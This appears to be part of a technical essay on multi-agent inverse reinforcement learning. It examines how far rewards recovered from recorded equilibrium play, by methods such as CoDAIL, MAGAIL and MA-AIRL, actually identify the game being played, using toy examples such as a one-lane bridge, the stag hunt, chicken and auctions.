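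The formula also shows that, for any reward that fits, λ log π_E,i(a | s) is the value of action a in state s, counting all its later consequences, minus the value of the state. Using λ log π_E,i as the reward therefore treats those later consequences as part of the immediate reward. Suppose a driver brakes before a bend to stay on the road. Under the log-policy reward, braking at that spot is rewarding in itself. This describes the recordings perfectly but adds no information to them, and it would be a poor guide to how the same driver would behave on a different road.

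### Why the scale of the reward matters

Because ε is in units of reward, we can make it as small as we like by shrinking the reward, which doesn't change anyone's best responses. The demonstrator from the one-state example, who takes its two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, is a convenient illustration, again with the reward λ log π_E:

| λ | Difference between the two rewards | Largest gain from deviating | Gain as a share of the difference |
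|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | 0.254 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.0847 | 0.0254 | 30% |
| 0.001 | 0.000847 | 0.000254 | 30% |

In the last row the demonstrator is in a 0.0003-Nash equilibrium, but its behaviour is the same as in the first row. The share stays at 30% because the demonstrator takes the worse action 30% of the time and loses the whole difference between the two actions each time. Any other reward that favours the first action gives the same share, because the share is just the recorded frequency of the worse action.

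Barbara and colleagues use the same scaling in one of their proofs. If a player can gain g by deviating under a payoff matrix, and g exceeds the permitted ε, they multiply the matrix by ε/g to reduce the gain to exactly ε. They keep all payoffs between −1 and 1, but this doesn't prevent payoffs from being scaled down towards zero. If all entries of a matrix lie between −ε/2 and ε/2, every behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium, because no two payoffs differ by more than ε.

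Setting a minimum scale for the reward as well makes the claim somewhat informative. If the rewards for the two actions must differ by 1, the 0.7/0.3 demonstrator is not in a 0.1-Nash equilibrium under any allowed reward. But with more actions, a reward can meet this requirement and still be uninformative. Suppose a demonstrator takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. A reward of 1 for the first two and 0 for the third has a range of 1, and the demonstrator could gain only 0.01 under it. This reward reflects only that the demonstrator avoids the third action.

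Dividing ε by the range of the reward is also unreliable because shaping can widen that range without changing any gain. It is safer to divide by the difference between the best and worst returns the agent could get while the others keep their policies, since shaping doesn't change this difference.

### The set of rewards that fit one equilibrium

Given this ambiguity, some researchers describe every reward that fits instead of picking one. For Markov games, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as all the rewards under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium from every state. The set has a simple form if each demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. For joint actions in which the others do what they did in the recordings, agent i's reward must be

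rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ E Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a)

Vᵢ can be any function of the state. Aᵢ is the penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, so it is zero for the action agent i took in the recordings and zero or positive for its other actions. For joint actions in which the other agents depart from their recorded actions, rᵢ can take any value. (The formula in a February 2025 version by Freihaut and Ramponi also fixes these rewards, which conflicts with one of their examples. The statement here follows the example.) For demonstrators who randomise, the condition applies to the average over the others' actions, and the penalty must be zero for every action that agent i sometimes takes.

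Most of the reward is unconstrained. With two agents and five actions each, agent i's reward has 25 entries per state, and the condition involves only the five in which the other agent takes its recorded action. With ten agents there are nearly ten million entries per state, and the condition still involves only five. At the one-lane bridge, suppose we see A go and B wait. Then A must like going at least as much as waiting if B waits, and B must like waiting at least as much as going if A goes. We can't infer from the recordings what A would want if B went, so a reward under which A likes a head-on collision could also fit them.

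The same observation can therefore fit games of different kinds. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare and a stag takes both of them to catch. In one version each earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If we observe only the first, these two games also fit:

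| | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 stag, player 2 hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 hare, player 2 stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first alternative, hunting stag is best whatever the other player does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. The second also has equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. If two agents learned to play one of these, the stag hunter could gain 1 in the true game by switching, and the hare hunter could gain 3.

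In a long game such errors add up. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that for any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a game in which an equilibrium under the recovered reward has a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ) under the true one, the largest order possible with bounded rewards. In their game, two agents each choose one of two actions at the start. If the choices match, the agents move to a state that gives a reward, and otherwise to one that gives none. If the rewarding states give 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, an agent in a mismatch could have gained 99 by matching. To check how often this happens, they ran 10,000 trials, each time recovering a reward from one equilibrium of this game, solving the recovered game and trying one of its equilibria in the original. The recovered rewards introduced new equilibria, and agents playing them were exploitable in the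 original game. This small game was built to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is elsewhere.

Estimating the feasible set from a finite number of recordings is also difficult, as Barbara and colleagues show for two players in a one-step game. An action that a player never takes may be worse than the ones it does take, but if the equilibrium is exact, an action taken even once in a million times must be exactly as good as the others taken. The two cases look the same in any realistic number of recordings but have very different feasible sets, so in general no method can estimate the set reliably. The problem goes away if we assume a minimum probability for every action that a player ever takes.

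Allowing a slack of ε also removes it. To estimate the payoffs to within η, with a probability of failure of at most δ, we then need a number of recordings of order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (η² ε)

where n is the number of actions. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this in general and that, for small η, simply plugging in the observed frequencies does as well. Halving ε doubles the number of recordings, so a stronger equilibrium claim costs more data. A larger ε makes the set easier to estimate partly because it lets in more rewards.

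### What randomness in the demonstrations adds

Freihaut and Ramponi address the ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrators are in a quantal response equilibrium. Every action then has positive probability, and the ratio of two actions' frequencies gives an equation for the difference in their average rewards, in units of λ. A pure equilibrium gives only inequalities, such as "stag is at least as good as hare".

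Their February version works this out for the stag hunt. Player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 does so 89% of the time. Let x be a player's gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If the game is symmetric, x and y are the same for both players, and the frequencies give two equations:

0.89x − 0.11y = λ₁ ln(0.78/0.22)

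0.78x − 0.22y = λ₂ ln(0.89/0.11)

The published entropy weights are 0.5 and 1, but these frequencies correspond to weights of 2 and 1. With those weights, x is about 3 and y is about 1, as in the true game. Both are positive, so the players want to coordinate, and neither alternative game fits any longer.

This result depends heavily on symmetry. Without it, player 1's behaviour gives only the first equation, which x = 0 and y = −23 also satisfy. A player with those values is indifferent between stag and hare when its partner hunts stag, but strongly prefers stag when its partner hunts hare. Even with symmetry, the scale has to be set separately, since doubling both entropy weights doubles both x and y. The two weights also have to differ, because with equal weights, players hunting stag at the same rate would give the same equation twice.

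When Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their test with quantal response demonstrations, no new pure equilibria appeared, and the recovered rewards correlated better with the true ones. They attribute this partly to the entropy bonus making the equilibrium unique, but it does so only if it is large enough. At the bridge with λ = 1, there are three quantal response equilibria, because either driver can be the one who mostly goes first, or both can toss coins. Once λ reaches 1.5, only the coin-tossing equilibrium remains. Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt also has three equilibria when λ is 0.1. The results probably improved because the demonstrators tried every action, which they do whether or not the equilibrium is unique.

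They also bound how much data is enough for an equilibrium of the recovered game to be within ε of equilibrium in the true one, counting the bonus in both. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

γ² R² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² p⁴)

where R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions, and p is the lowest probability with which a demonstrator takes any action. The bound assumes that the learner can try out any joint action in any state. With more agents, |A||B| becomes the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially. The factor 1/p⁴ is the price of learning from rare actions. At the bridge with λ = 1, in the equilibrium where A mostly goes first, each driver takes its less usual action 7% of the time, and the factor is about 42,000. With λ = 0.5 this falls to 0.26%, and the factor is about 24 billion. This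 is an upper bound, so much less data may do in practice, but it does suggest that nearly deterministic demonstrators are the hardest to learn rewards from.

Even unlimited data would leave most of the reward undetermined. In each state, agent 1's reward has |A||B| entries but its policy gives only |A| conditions. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that without further assumptions we can identify at most agent 1's average reward for each of its actions, given agent 2's behaviour.

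A recovered reward can still be useful when the environment changes. In one experiment, two agents learned to cross a three-by-three grid to their goals, and their actions were recorded. The reward chosen from the feasible set was the one that made the recorded actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Behaviour cloning did better at first in the original grid. When an obstacle then blocked one agent's usual route, the cloned policy never reached its goal, while policies trained on the recovered reward did better, especially with more samples. The demonstrators were in a pure equilibrium, where the reward is most ambiguous, so a sensible rule for choosing a reward can matter as much as the size of the feasible set.

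### Predicting play against new opponents

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) had already studied this ambiguity in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Liu and colleagues, they solve one single-agent problem per agent and prove that the demonstrators are in an ε-Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards. Their approach differs from CoDAIL in requiring what they call utility matching. Any policy that is optimal under the recovered reward must earn within ε of what the demonstrator earns, under every reward in a chosen class. The zero reward generally fails this test because every policy is optimal under it, including ones that earn far less than the demonstrator.

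Utility matching makes the result stronger in one-step games. If the demonstrators play a δ-Nash equilibrium under the true rewards, and the reward class includes those rewards, then the learned policies are a (2Nε + δ)-Nash equilibrium under them. But utility matching doesn't rule out the log-policy reward. If the learner also maximises an entropy bonus, the optimal policy under that reward is the demonstrator's own, so the match is perfect. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such a learned reward can reproduce the behaviour without revealing the nature of the game.

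Fu and colleagues use the game of chicken as an example, in which two drivers head for the same crossing and each can swerve or go straight. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10. Fu and colleagues recorded one driver swerving and the other going straight, then ran their method with rewards that depend only on a driver's own action. The recovered reward for the driver who swerved was 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. For the driver who went straight, it was −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. Both rewards fit the recordings exactly, and both drivers appear to be getting what they want.

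Fu and colleagues call this a cooperative game, but neither driver cares what the other does, so no interaction is left. They had fixed the overall size of the reward, which ruled out the zero reward, but this was evidently not enough to recover the right kind of game.

To measure how well a recovered reward captures a game, they define player-agnostic rationality. A recovered reward r̂ᵢ meets this standard to within ε if, for every agent i and all possible policies π₋ᵢ of the others,

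| max V̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

where V̂ᵢ is the return under the recovered reward, Vᵢ is the return under the true one, and both maxima are over agent i's policies. In chicken, the driver who swerved can really earn −1 at best against someone who goes straight and 1 against someone who swerves. The recovered reward gives 0.255 in both cases, so it is off by 1.255 in the first. This is large for a game in which, crashes aside, payoffs run only from −1 to 1.

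Testing a reward against new opponents is a good idea, but the definition compares only how much an agent can earn and ignores how the agent earns it. If we swapped the rewards for swerving and going straight throughout, every maximum would stay the same, and the recovered reward would get a perfect score even though the best action under it would always be the wrong one. The definition also penalises harmless changes, such as doubling a correct reward. It works better as an additional requirement for rewards that already fit the recordings and have the right scale.

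Fu and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the standard. One is to record the same agent playing against different opponents. The other, which they test, is to limit the possible rewards until only one fits. Auctions are well suited to this because the rules are public and the only unknown is how much each bidder values the item. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, it is best to bid one's true value, so we can take each bid as the bidder's value.

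In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and bidders do better to bid less than the item is worth to them. A standard argument from economics still recovers the value. If a bid b wins with probability G(b), a bidder with value v maximises (v − b)G(b), and therefore

v = b + G(b)/G′(b)

We can estimate G from the rivals' recorded bids. Against one rival whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G(b) = b, so a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. The scale of the values is fixed because each unit of money paid lowers the bidder's payoff by one unit. Unlike the CoDAIL claim, the claim that the bids are best responses could turn out to be false. If the implied values fell as the bids rose, no set of values would make the bids best responses.

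Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders and recovered their average valuations fairly accurately. They then lowered the average valuations of three of the bidders by 1 and measured how well the fourth did in a first-price auction against these weaker rivals, depending on what it had learned from the original one:

| What the bidder uses | Payoff against the original rivals | Payoff against weaker rivals |
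|---|---|---|
| Its true valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| A copied bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| A reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| A reward with one unknown, the valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network's reward earned 87% of what the true valuation earned against the original rivals, but only 79% against the weaker ones. The reward with a single unknown earned at least 98% against both. The copied rule varied so much between runs that its small lead over the neural network means little. The experiment supports the argument that a flexible reward can fit the recorded game and still miss what the bidder wants. However, the experiment favoured the simpler reward, because the simulated bidders' true rewards had exactly the form it assumed.

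### A parallel in economics

Economists have had a similar debate about quantal response equilibrium. In the original version, each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. The entropy bonus corresponds to one distribution of these errors. The theory became popular because it fits people's behaviour in laboratory games well. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved that without further assumptions about the errors, the theory can fit any distribution of behaviour in any one-step game, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

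In an original example based on the bridge game, suppose both drivers wait nine times in ten, so usually neither goes. Each would earn 2.4 more on average by going than by waiting. Now suppose each driver's error favours waiting by 3 with probability 0.9 and going by 27 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, so the drivers have no overall bias. Yet each waits exactly nine times in ten, and this absurd behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium.

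A stronger assumption about the errors rules it out. If the errors for the two actions are independent and have the same distribution, they don't favour either action, so a driver must take the better action at least half the time. Observing two drivers who each wait nine times in ten would then refute the theory. The entropy bonus satisfies this assumption, so it makes testable predictions when we know the payoffs.

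In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the freedom to fit any behaviour comes from the errors. When researchers recover a reward, they fix the errors by choosing λ but leave the payoffs free. Free payoffs are enough to fit any behaviour in which players act independently and every action has positive probability.

### Restrictions that would make the claim testable

The CoDAIL theorem applies to recordings of a single group, allows almost any reward, and does not fix the reward's scale. Changing any one of these would help, but each change has a drawback.

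Limiting the possible rewards works well in auctions because the rules determine nearly everything in advance. For Markov games, Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are the sum of one part depending on the agent's own action and another depending on the other agent's. They can then identify the reward up to a constant, given recordings from two suitable environments. But in a one-step game with such a reward, an agent's best action never depends on what the other agent does. The restriction therefore excludes many interesting games, including the bridge game and chicken.

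Another option is to require one reward to fit several equilibria. If we see both conventions at the bridge, we learn that each driver prefers to go when the other waits and to wait when the other goes, as in the true game. For this reason, Freihaut and Ramponi propose defining the feasible set by all the equilibria of the true game. They concede that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. Also, a real group of drivers will usually have settled on one convention, so we would not see the other.

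Recordings of the same agent with several opponents are probably more realistic. Suppose A meets drivers who go 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and A knows which type it is facing. With an entropy bonus, A's log-odds of going must change linearly with how often the other driver goes, because A's average reward does. If A goes 92% of the time against the first type and 50% against the second, it has to go about 8% of the time against the third. If it still went half the time against the third, no single reward would fit, whatever the value of λ. The log-policy reward taken from the first set of recordings already fails on the second set, because it implies that A will go 92% of the time against everyone.

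The test applies to equilibrium with the entropy bonus. The weaker claim that A is in an ε-Nash equilibrium would hold however many opponents were used, since a reward close enough to zero still satisfies it. Varying the opponents must therefore be combined with a fixed scale, such as money in an auction or a known payoff for at least one outcome.

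## Theory on whether the recovered reward leads back to the behaviour

For a single agent with an entropy bonus, the recovered reward has one optimal policy, which is the demonstrator's, so the behaviour can be recovered from the reward. With several agents, this can fail even if the recovered reward is exactly the true one, because a game can have several equilibria under the same reward.

### Two drivers who keep right

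Suppose two drivers meet on a road without markings, and in the recordings both always keep right. An obvious reward gives each driver 1 if they keep to matching sides and 0 if they don't. Both keeping right is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is both keeping left. Each driver earns 1 in either case, even though drivers who keep left never act as the recorded drivers did. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses a side by tossing a coin and earns 0.5 on average. Song and colleagues' highest-entropy rule again selects this equilibrium, although it has the lowest average reward of the three.

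An entropy bonus doesn't help much. As in the bridge example, both conventions persist when λ is small. Once λ is large enough to make the equilibrium unique (0.5 in this game), each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability.

A different reward does lead back to the recordings, by leaving out the interaction between drivers. If each driver earns 1 for keeping right whatever the other does, both keeping right is the only equilibrium. But a driver with this reward would also keep right on a road where everyone else keeps left.

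We could combine the two with a reward of 1 for matching and a bonus c for keeping right. If both drivers keep left, one who switches alone loses 1 and gains c, so keeping left stops being an equilibrium only when c exceeds 1. Keeping right is then best whatever the other driver does. Rewards of this form therefore give a unique equilibrium only when keeping right is worth more than avoiding a collision.

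In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) found that the same reward led to two different driving conventions in simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse in a group that used the other convention. They had all trained on the true reward, so recovering it perfectly would not have prevented this mismatch.

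There can be many more conventions. In another of their games, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks is the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and pairs that trained separately could not communicate.

The training algorithm also affects which equilibrium agents reach. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of the stag hunt in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a plant, and both agents earn 5 if they reach the stag together. Agents that learned independently under this reward did not learn to hunt together in any run, although hunting earns more. Early in training, the partner is rarely at the stag, so going there is rarely rewarded. The researchers had to change the payoffs during training to produce hunters. If the demonstrators had been hunters, solving the game under their true reward with this algorithm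 would have produced foragers.

Their remedy is to use a few recorded actions during training. The agents maximise their reward plus a term for how probable their policies make those actions. In the traffic game, two observations per agent were enough to select the right convention, though behaviour cloning alone learned poor policies from so little data. In the stag hunt, a moderate number of observations often led the agents to hunt. Recordings can therefore be useful even when the reward is known, because they show which equilibrium the group has settled on.

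Forcing agents to act as recorded during training can create new equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example in which five agents each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other agent who chooses the same. The pure equilibria are all A and all B. If we force one agent to choose A, it also becomes an equilibrium for the other four to choose B. Using the recordings only to set the starting policies avoids this. They prove that doing so can only increase the number of starting points that lead to the demonstrated convention, for a class of two-player games in which following a convention becomes more attractive the more closely the partner follows it.

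### How far an approximate equilibrium can be from an exact one

Even if the game under the recovered reward has a single exact equilibrium, the demonstrators' behaviour may be very different from it, because the CoDAIL theorem shows only that they are in an approximate equilibrium. Suppose an agent has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.99. Always taking the second is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium is to always take the first. In general, if one action's reward is g lower than the other's, the agent can take it with probability up to ε/g in an ε-Nash equilibrium. With two actions, one step and λ = 0.1, the worst-case ε is 0.069, so the theorem alone does not constrain how an agent chooses between actions whose rewards differ by less than that.

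The agent loses only 0.01 by taking the second action, but its choice can greatly affect other agents' returns. Suppose a second agent has no decision to make and receives 1 when the first agent takes the second action and 0 otherwise. If the first agent always takes the second action in the demonstrations, the second agent's return falls from 1 to 0 when the demonstrated behaviour is replaced with the exact equilibrium. The value gap is then 1, although ε is 0.01. The gap would still be 1 if the first agent's rewards for the two actions were 1 and 0.999999.

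The driving game doesn't have this problem. With the matching reward and ε = 0.01, every approximate equilibrium has probabilities within about 0.01 of those in one of the three exact equilibria. The only difficulty is that we don't know which of the three to expect.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, studied how large this distance can be in general. In any one game, approximate equilibria do get close to exact ones as ε shrinks, but how small ε has to be depends on the game. For two players, they prove that we can guarantee a distance of at most δ with an ε whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in δ. With three or more players, there are games with a single equilibrium where ε can be as small as

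1 / 2^(2^(nᶜ))

for some constant c, where n measures the size of the game, and an ε-Nash equilibrium can still be almost as far from the exact one as possible. Some action can have a probability close to 0 in one and close to 1 in the other.

Such games exist because a small game can encode extremely small numbers. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games whose equilibrium probabilities are the results of arithmetic steps like these, so that a player's choice can depend on a difference of this size. Any realistic ε is far larger than that difference, so it allows either choice. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system whose forces almost balance but whose nearest resting point is far away.

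A more precise solver would not be a practical remedy in general. In a three-player game with only one equilibrium, even telling whether an action's equilibrium probability is near 0 or near 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, nobody had found an efficient algorithm for that problem.

These games are artificial, and ordinary traffic probably doesn't depend on differences of 10⁻³⁰⁸, but they rule out a general theorem that demonstrators with a small ε must behave much like the exact equilibrium of the recovered game. To draw that conclusion for a particular game, we need to know something about it, such as how much worse the second-best action is in each state.

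### What the MAGAIL theorems prove

Song and colleagues tried to prove that solving the recovered game does lead back to the demonstrators. Their algorithm, MAGAIL, is the multi-agent version of adversarial imitation. They turn the conditions for a Nash equilibrium into a penalty for violations. The penalty weights each sequence of states and actions by how likely an agent is to produce it when it follows an alternative policy πᵢ while the others stay with the demonstrators' policies. For long sequences, the total approaches

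Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π_E) ]

This is the sum of what each agent would gain by deviating alone. The inverse step searches for rewards that make the largest such sum as small as possible, after allowing for the entropy bonus and the penalty ψ on rewards.

Their Theorem 6 describes what happens when we then solve the game under these rewards. It assumes that ψ is a sum of separate convex penalties, one for each agent's reward, and that each recovered game has a unique solution. The result is the set of policies that minimises

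Σᵢ [ ψᵢ*(ρ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) − ρ(π_E)) − λH(πᵢ) ]

Each term measures how much the group's occupancy measure changes when a learner replaces one demonstrator. The other agents are still the demonstrators, as in the CoDAIL theorem.

The proof solves one single-agent problem per agent and combines the answers. The combination solves the game only if the solver could not return a different equilibrium, so the theorem has to assume that the solution is unique. A game with several equilibria can still meet this assumption, because it may have only one solution under the highest-entropy rule.

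The driving game is an original counterexample to this weaker reading. If ψ allows only the matching reward and the inverse step omits the entropy bonus, each driver has a unique best response to the other, which is to keep right. The game also has a unique highest-entropy equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side by tossing a coin, but the theorem's formula gives two drivers who keep right. The theorem therefore needs the recovered game to have only one equilibrium before any selection rule is applied.

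Proposition 7 in the same paper avoids this problem because it doesn't involve solving a game. It uses the adversarial penalty and sets λ to zero, leaving only the mismatch between occupancy measures to minimise. Song and colleagues conclude that π_E is the unique minimiser whether we place one learner at a time among the demonstrators or let all the learners play together. The second case matters because it is the only one possible in training.

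The entropy term must be removed because an agent's entropy depends on the states it visits, which depend on the other agents. Suppose a driver acts randomly only at one junction. The more often other drivers force it through that junction, the higher its discounted entropy. The same policy can therefore have different entropy among demonstrators than among learners, so the two problems may no longer have the same solution.

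Under Proposition 7, the learned policies will behave like the demonstrators, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. But the decentralised version of MAGAIL gives each agent a discriminator whose only inputs are the state and that agent's own action, which is a weaker test if the demonstrators' choices are linked. At the one-lane bridge, for example, neither discriminator can distinguish coin-tossers from drivers who obey the traffic light, although only the coin-tossers meet head-on.

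### Training with learned opponents

The CoDAIL theorem is about an agent's best response to the demonstrators, but the algorithm has only their recordings and cannot let a learner play against them. Liu and colleagues therefore train all the learners together. They derive a weight that would correct for the change of opponents:

α = ρ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) / ρ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

This is how often a state and joint action occur with the demonstrators as opponents, divided by how often they occur with the learned opponents. Suppose the demonstrated partner always keeps right, but the learned partner does so 20% of the time. Meetings in which the learned partner keeps right get a weight of 5, and the others get 0. The learner then trains as though its partner always kept right.

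In practice, Liu and colleagues set α to 1 because the frequencies are hard to estimate and the weights could make training very noisy. They report that this change has no significant effect on performance. Noise is a real concern because the weights can become large. If the learned opponents make each recorded choice only 90% as often as the demonstrators do, a situation that depends on 50 such choices gets a weight of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194. If the learned opponents never do what the demonstrators did, no finite weight can correct for the difference.

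With α fixed at 1, however, each agent learns to respond to the current learned opponents, so the theorem no longer describes what the algorithm computes. CoDAIL's discriminators take the joint action as input. Suppose the recordings show both drivers keeping right, but both learned drivers keep left. The discriminators give this pair of actions a low score, but they also give a low score when only one driver keeps right, so neither driver can improve its score by switching alone. A driver paired with a demonstrator would improve its score by switching. The discriminators have in effect recreated the matching reward, including its second equilibrium.

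This deadlock is easy to break. If each driver sometimes tries the right, both will discover that driving there earns more reward. Liu and colleagues also begin with behaviour cloning, which would normally start the drivers on the correct side. MAGAIL's separate discriminators avoid the deadlock altogether, because each one rewards its driver for keeping right whatever the other does. Like the hand-written version of that reward, they protect the convention by removing the interaction between the drivers.

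Once the learned opponents behave exactly like the demonstrators, α is 1, so fixing it at 1 doesn't prevent a perfect match. When the match is imperfect, the difference can be large. Suppose ten learned drivers each keep right 99% of the time. Somebody is on the wrong side in 1% of cases when one of them drives with nine demonstrators, and in almost 10% when all ten drive together.

CoDAIL also gives each agent a model that predicts what the others will do. In the update that Liu and colleagues describe, the discriminator receives the agent's action together with its prediction of the others' actions. An original example, in which the demonstrators obey the traffic light, shows how this can go wrong. Driver A predicts half the time that B will go and half the time that B will wait, and always does the opposite of what it predicts for B. The pairs of A's actions and predictions then match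 the recordings perfectly. B does the same with its own predictions about A. But the predictions are private, so the two drivers actually choose independently at random and earn 2 each instead of 3.5. The discriminators cannot detect this failure because they compare the recordings with predicted interactions rather than real ones.

### Why a plain discriminator loses the reward

For a given learned policy π, the best possible discriminator is

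D(s, a) = ρ_π_E(s, a) / (ρ_π_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Once the learned behaviour matches the recordings, D is 0.5 everywhere and the training reward is constant. Before that, the reward depends on the learner as much as on the demonstrator. Take a demonstrator who keeps right 95% of the time:

| How often the learner keeps right | D for keeping right | D for keeping left | Action with the higher reward |
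|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.20 | Right |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.83 | Left |

In the last row, the learner keeps right too often, so the discriminator rewards it for keeping left. This reward helps correct the policy but gives no information about what the demonstrator prefers. If we saved the constant reward from the middle row and solved the game again with an entropy bonus, we would get drivers who choose left or right with equal probability, because only the learned policy preserves the convention. In practice, training usually stops before a perfect match, and the saved reward then mostly reflects the learner's remaining errors.

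Liu and colleagues nevertheless rely on the discriminator to recover the reward in their equilibrium claim.

### How MA-AIRL keeps a reward

Yu and colleagues avoid this by building the learner's own policy into the discriminator. For agent i, it has the form

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / [ exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s) ]

Here qᵢ is the learner's current policy, which is already available, so the discriminator only has to learn fᵢ. The training reward is log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), which simplifies to fᵢ − log qᵢ. The learner therefore maximises fᵢ plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1.

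At a perfect match Dᵢ is still 0.5, but this now requires exp(fᵢ) to equal the demonstrator's action probability, so fᵢ settles at log π_E,i. For the driver who keeps right 95% of the time, fᵢ is −0.05 for keeping right and −3.00 for keeping left. A driver who maximises this reward with λ = 1 keeps right 95% of the time, as in the recordings.

The method can thus lead from the reward back to the behaviour, but it does so through the log-policy reward, which fits any behaviour that has some randomness. For demonstrators who act independently, fᵢ does not depend on what the other agents do. In the driving example, fᵢ is another reward for keeping right whatever the other drivers do.

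To get closer to the true reward, Yu and colleagues split fᵢ into two parts:

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

The method returns gᵢ as the recovered reward, while hᵢ is meant to absorb reward shaping. For a single agent, the paper cites a result that gᵢ matches the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions. Separating gᵢ from hᵢ can help only if there is more than one state. With one state, hᵢ is a constant, so gᵢ is still the log-policy reward up to a constant.

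### What MA-AIRL's equilibrium concept assumes

Yu and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), in which agents take turns redrawing their actions. In a one-shot game, every action always has some chance of being drawn, so the long-run frequencies of the actions don't depend on where the process starts. Each reward therefore has exactly one LSBRE for a given order of turns, so there is no need to choose among several equilibria.

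It does this by averaging over the conventions. Suppose matching sides is worth 5λ to each driver. If both keep right, a driver redrawing its action switches to the left about once in 149 times. But the process runs long enough to change conventions repeatedly, so in the long run both drivers keep right in 49.7% of meetings and left in another 49.7%. Real drivers who have settled on the right stay there, so this reward doesn't describe them.

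To fit drivers who nearly always keep right, MA-AIRL has to give them a preference for the right. With an added bonus of 2.3λ for keeping right, the process has both drivers on the right 99 times as often as on the left. Removing the other Nash equilibrium, in which both keep left, would take a bonus of 5λ. But the drivers may have no such preference and keep right only because everyone else does. The fit is even more misleading if they make their few mistakes independently, because a driver's chance of keeping right is then the same whichever side the other takes, and so the recovered reward gives no value to matching.

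The concept also works best when the agents' ways of responding to one another are compatible, that is, when a single joint distribution can produce all of them. Yu and colleagues note that this holds for agents with the same reward. Their responses are not compatible if one driver, the pursuer, wants to match the other's side and the other, the evader, wants to avoid a match. Suppose the pursuer picks the evader's current side 90% of the time, and the evader picks the side opposite the pursuer 90% of the time. They are then on the same side 90% of the time right after the pursuer's turn, but only 10% of the time right after the evader's. If we record the outcome after the evader's turn, the pursuer appears to be avoiding the evader. The result that each agent's policy is optimal with an entropy bonus, given the others' actions, therefore doesn't hold in this game.

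Yu and colleagues respond that the process nearly reproduces such response rules when they come from a large dataset. This is reassuring if the rules were fitted to recordings of a single joint behaviour, because they would then be almost compatible. It is less reassuring if we start from an arbitrary set of competing rewards, as we would when solving a recovered game in a new environment.

The assumption that the demonstrators play a unique LSBRE also matters for estimating the reward, which must belong to a chosen family of functions. The joint probability of the agents' actions has no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues maximise a pseudolikelihood instead, which is the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did, given the others' actions. With enough recordings, this gives the same reward as maximising the true probability, provided that the recordings come from an LSBRE.

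The learned policies don't quite fit the LSBRE concept either. Agents' actions can be correlated in an LSBRE, but each policy qᵢ in the algorithm depends only on the state. If the demonstrators obey a traffic light that the recordings don't show, MA-AIRL could in principle recover a reward whose LSBRE comes close to their behaviour, but the policies it trains could not reproduce that behaviour because they act independently given the state.

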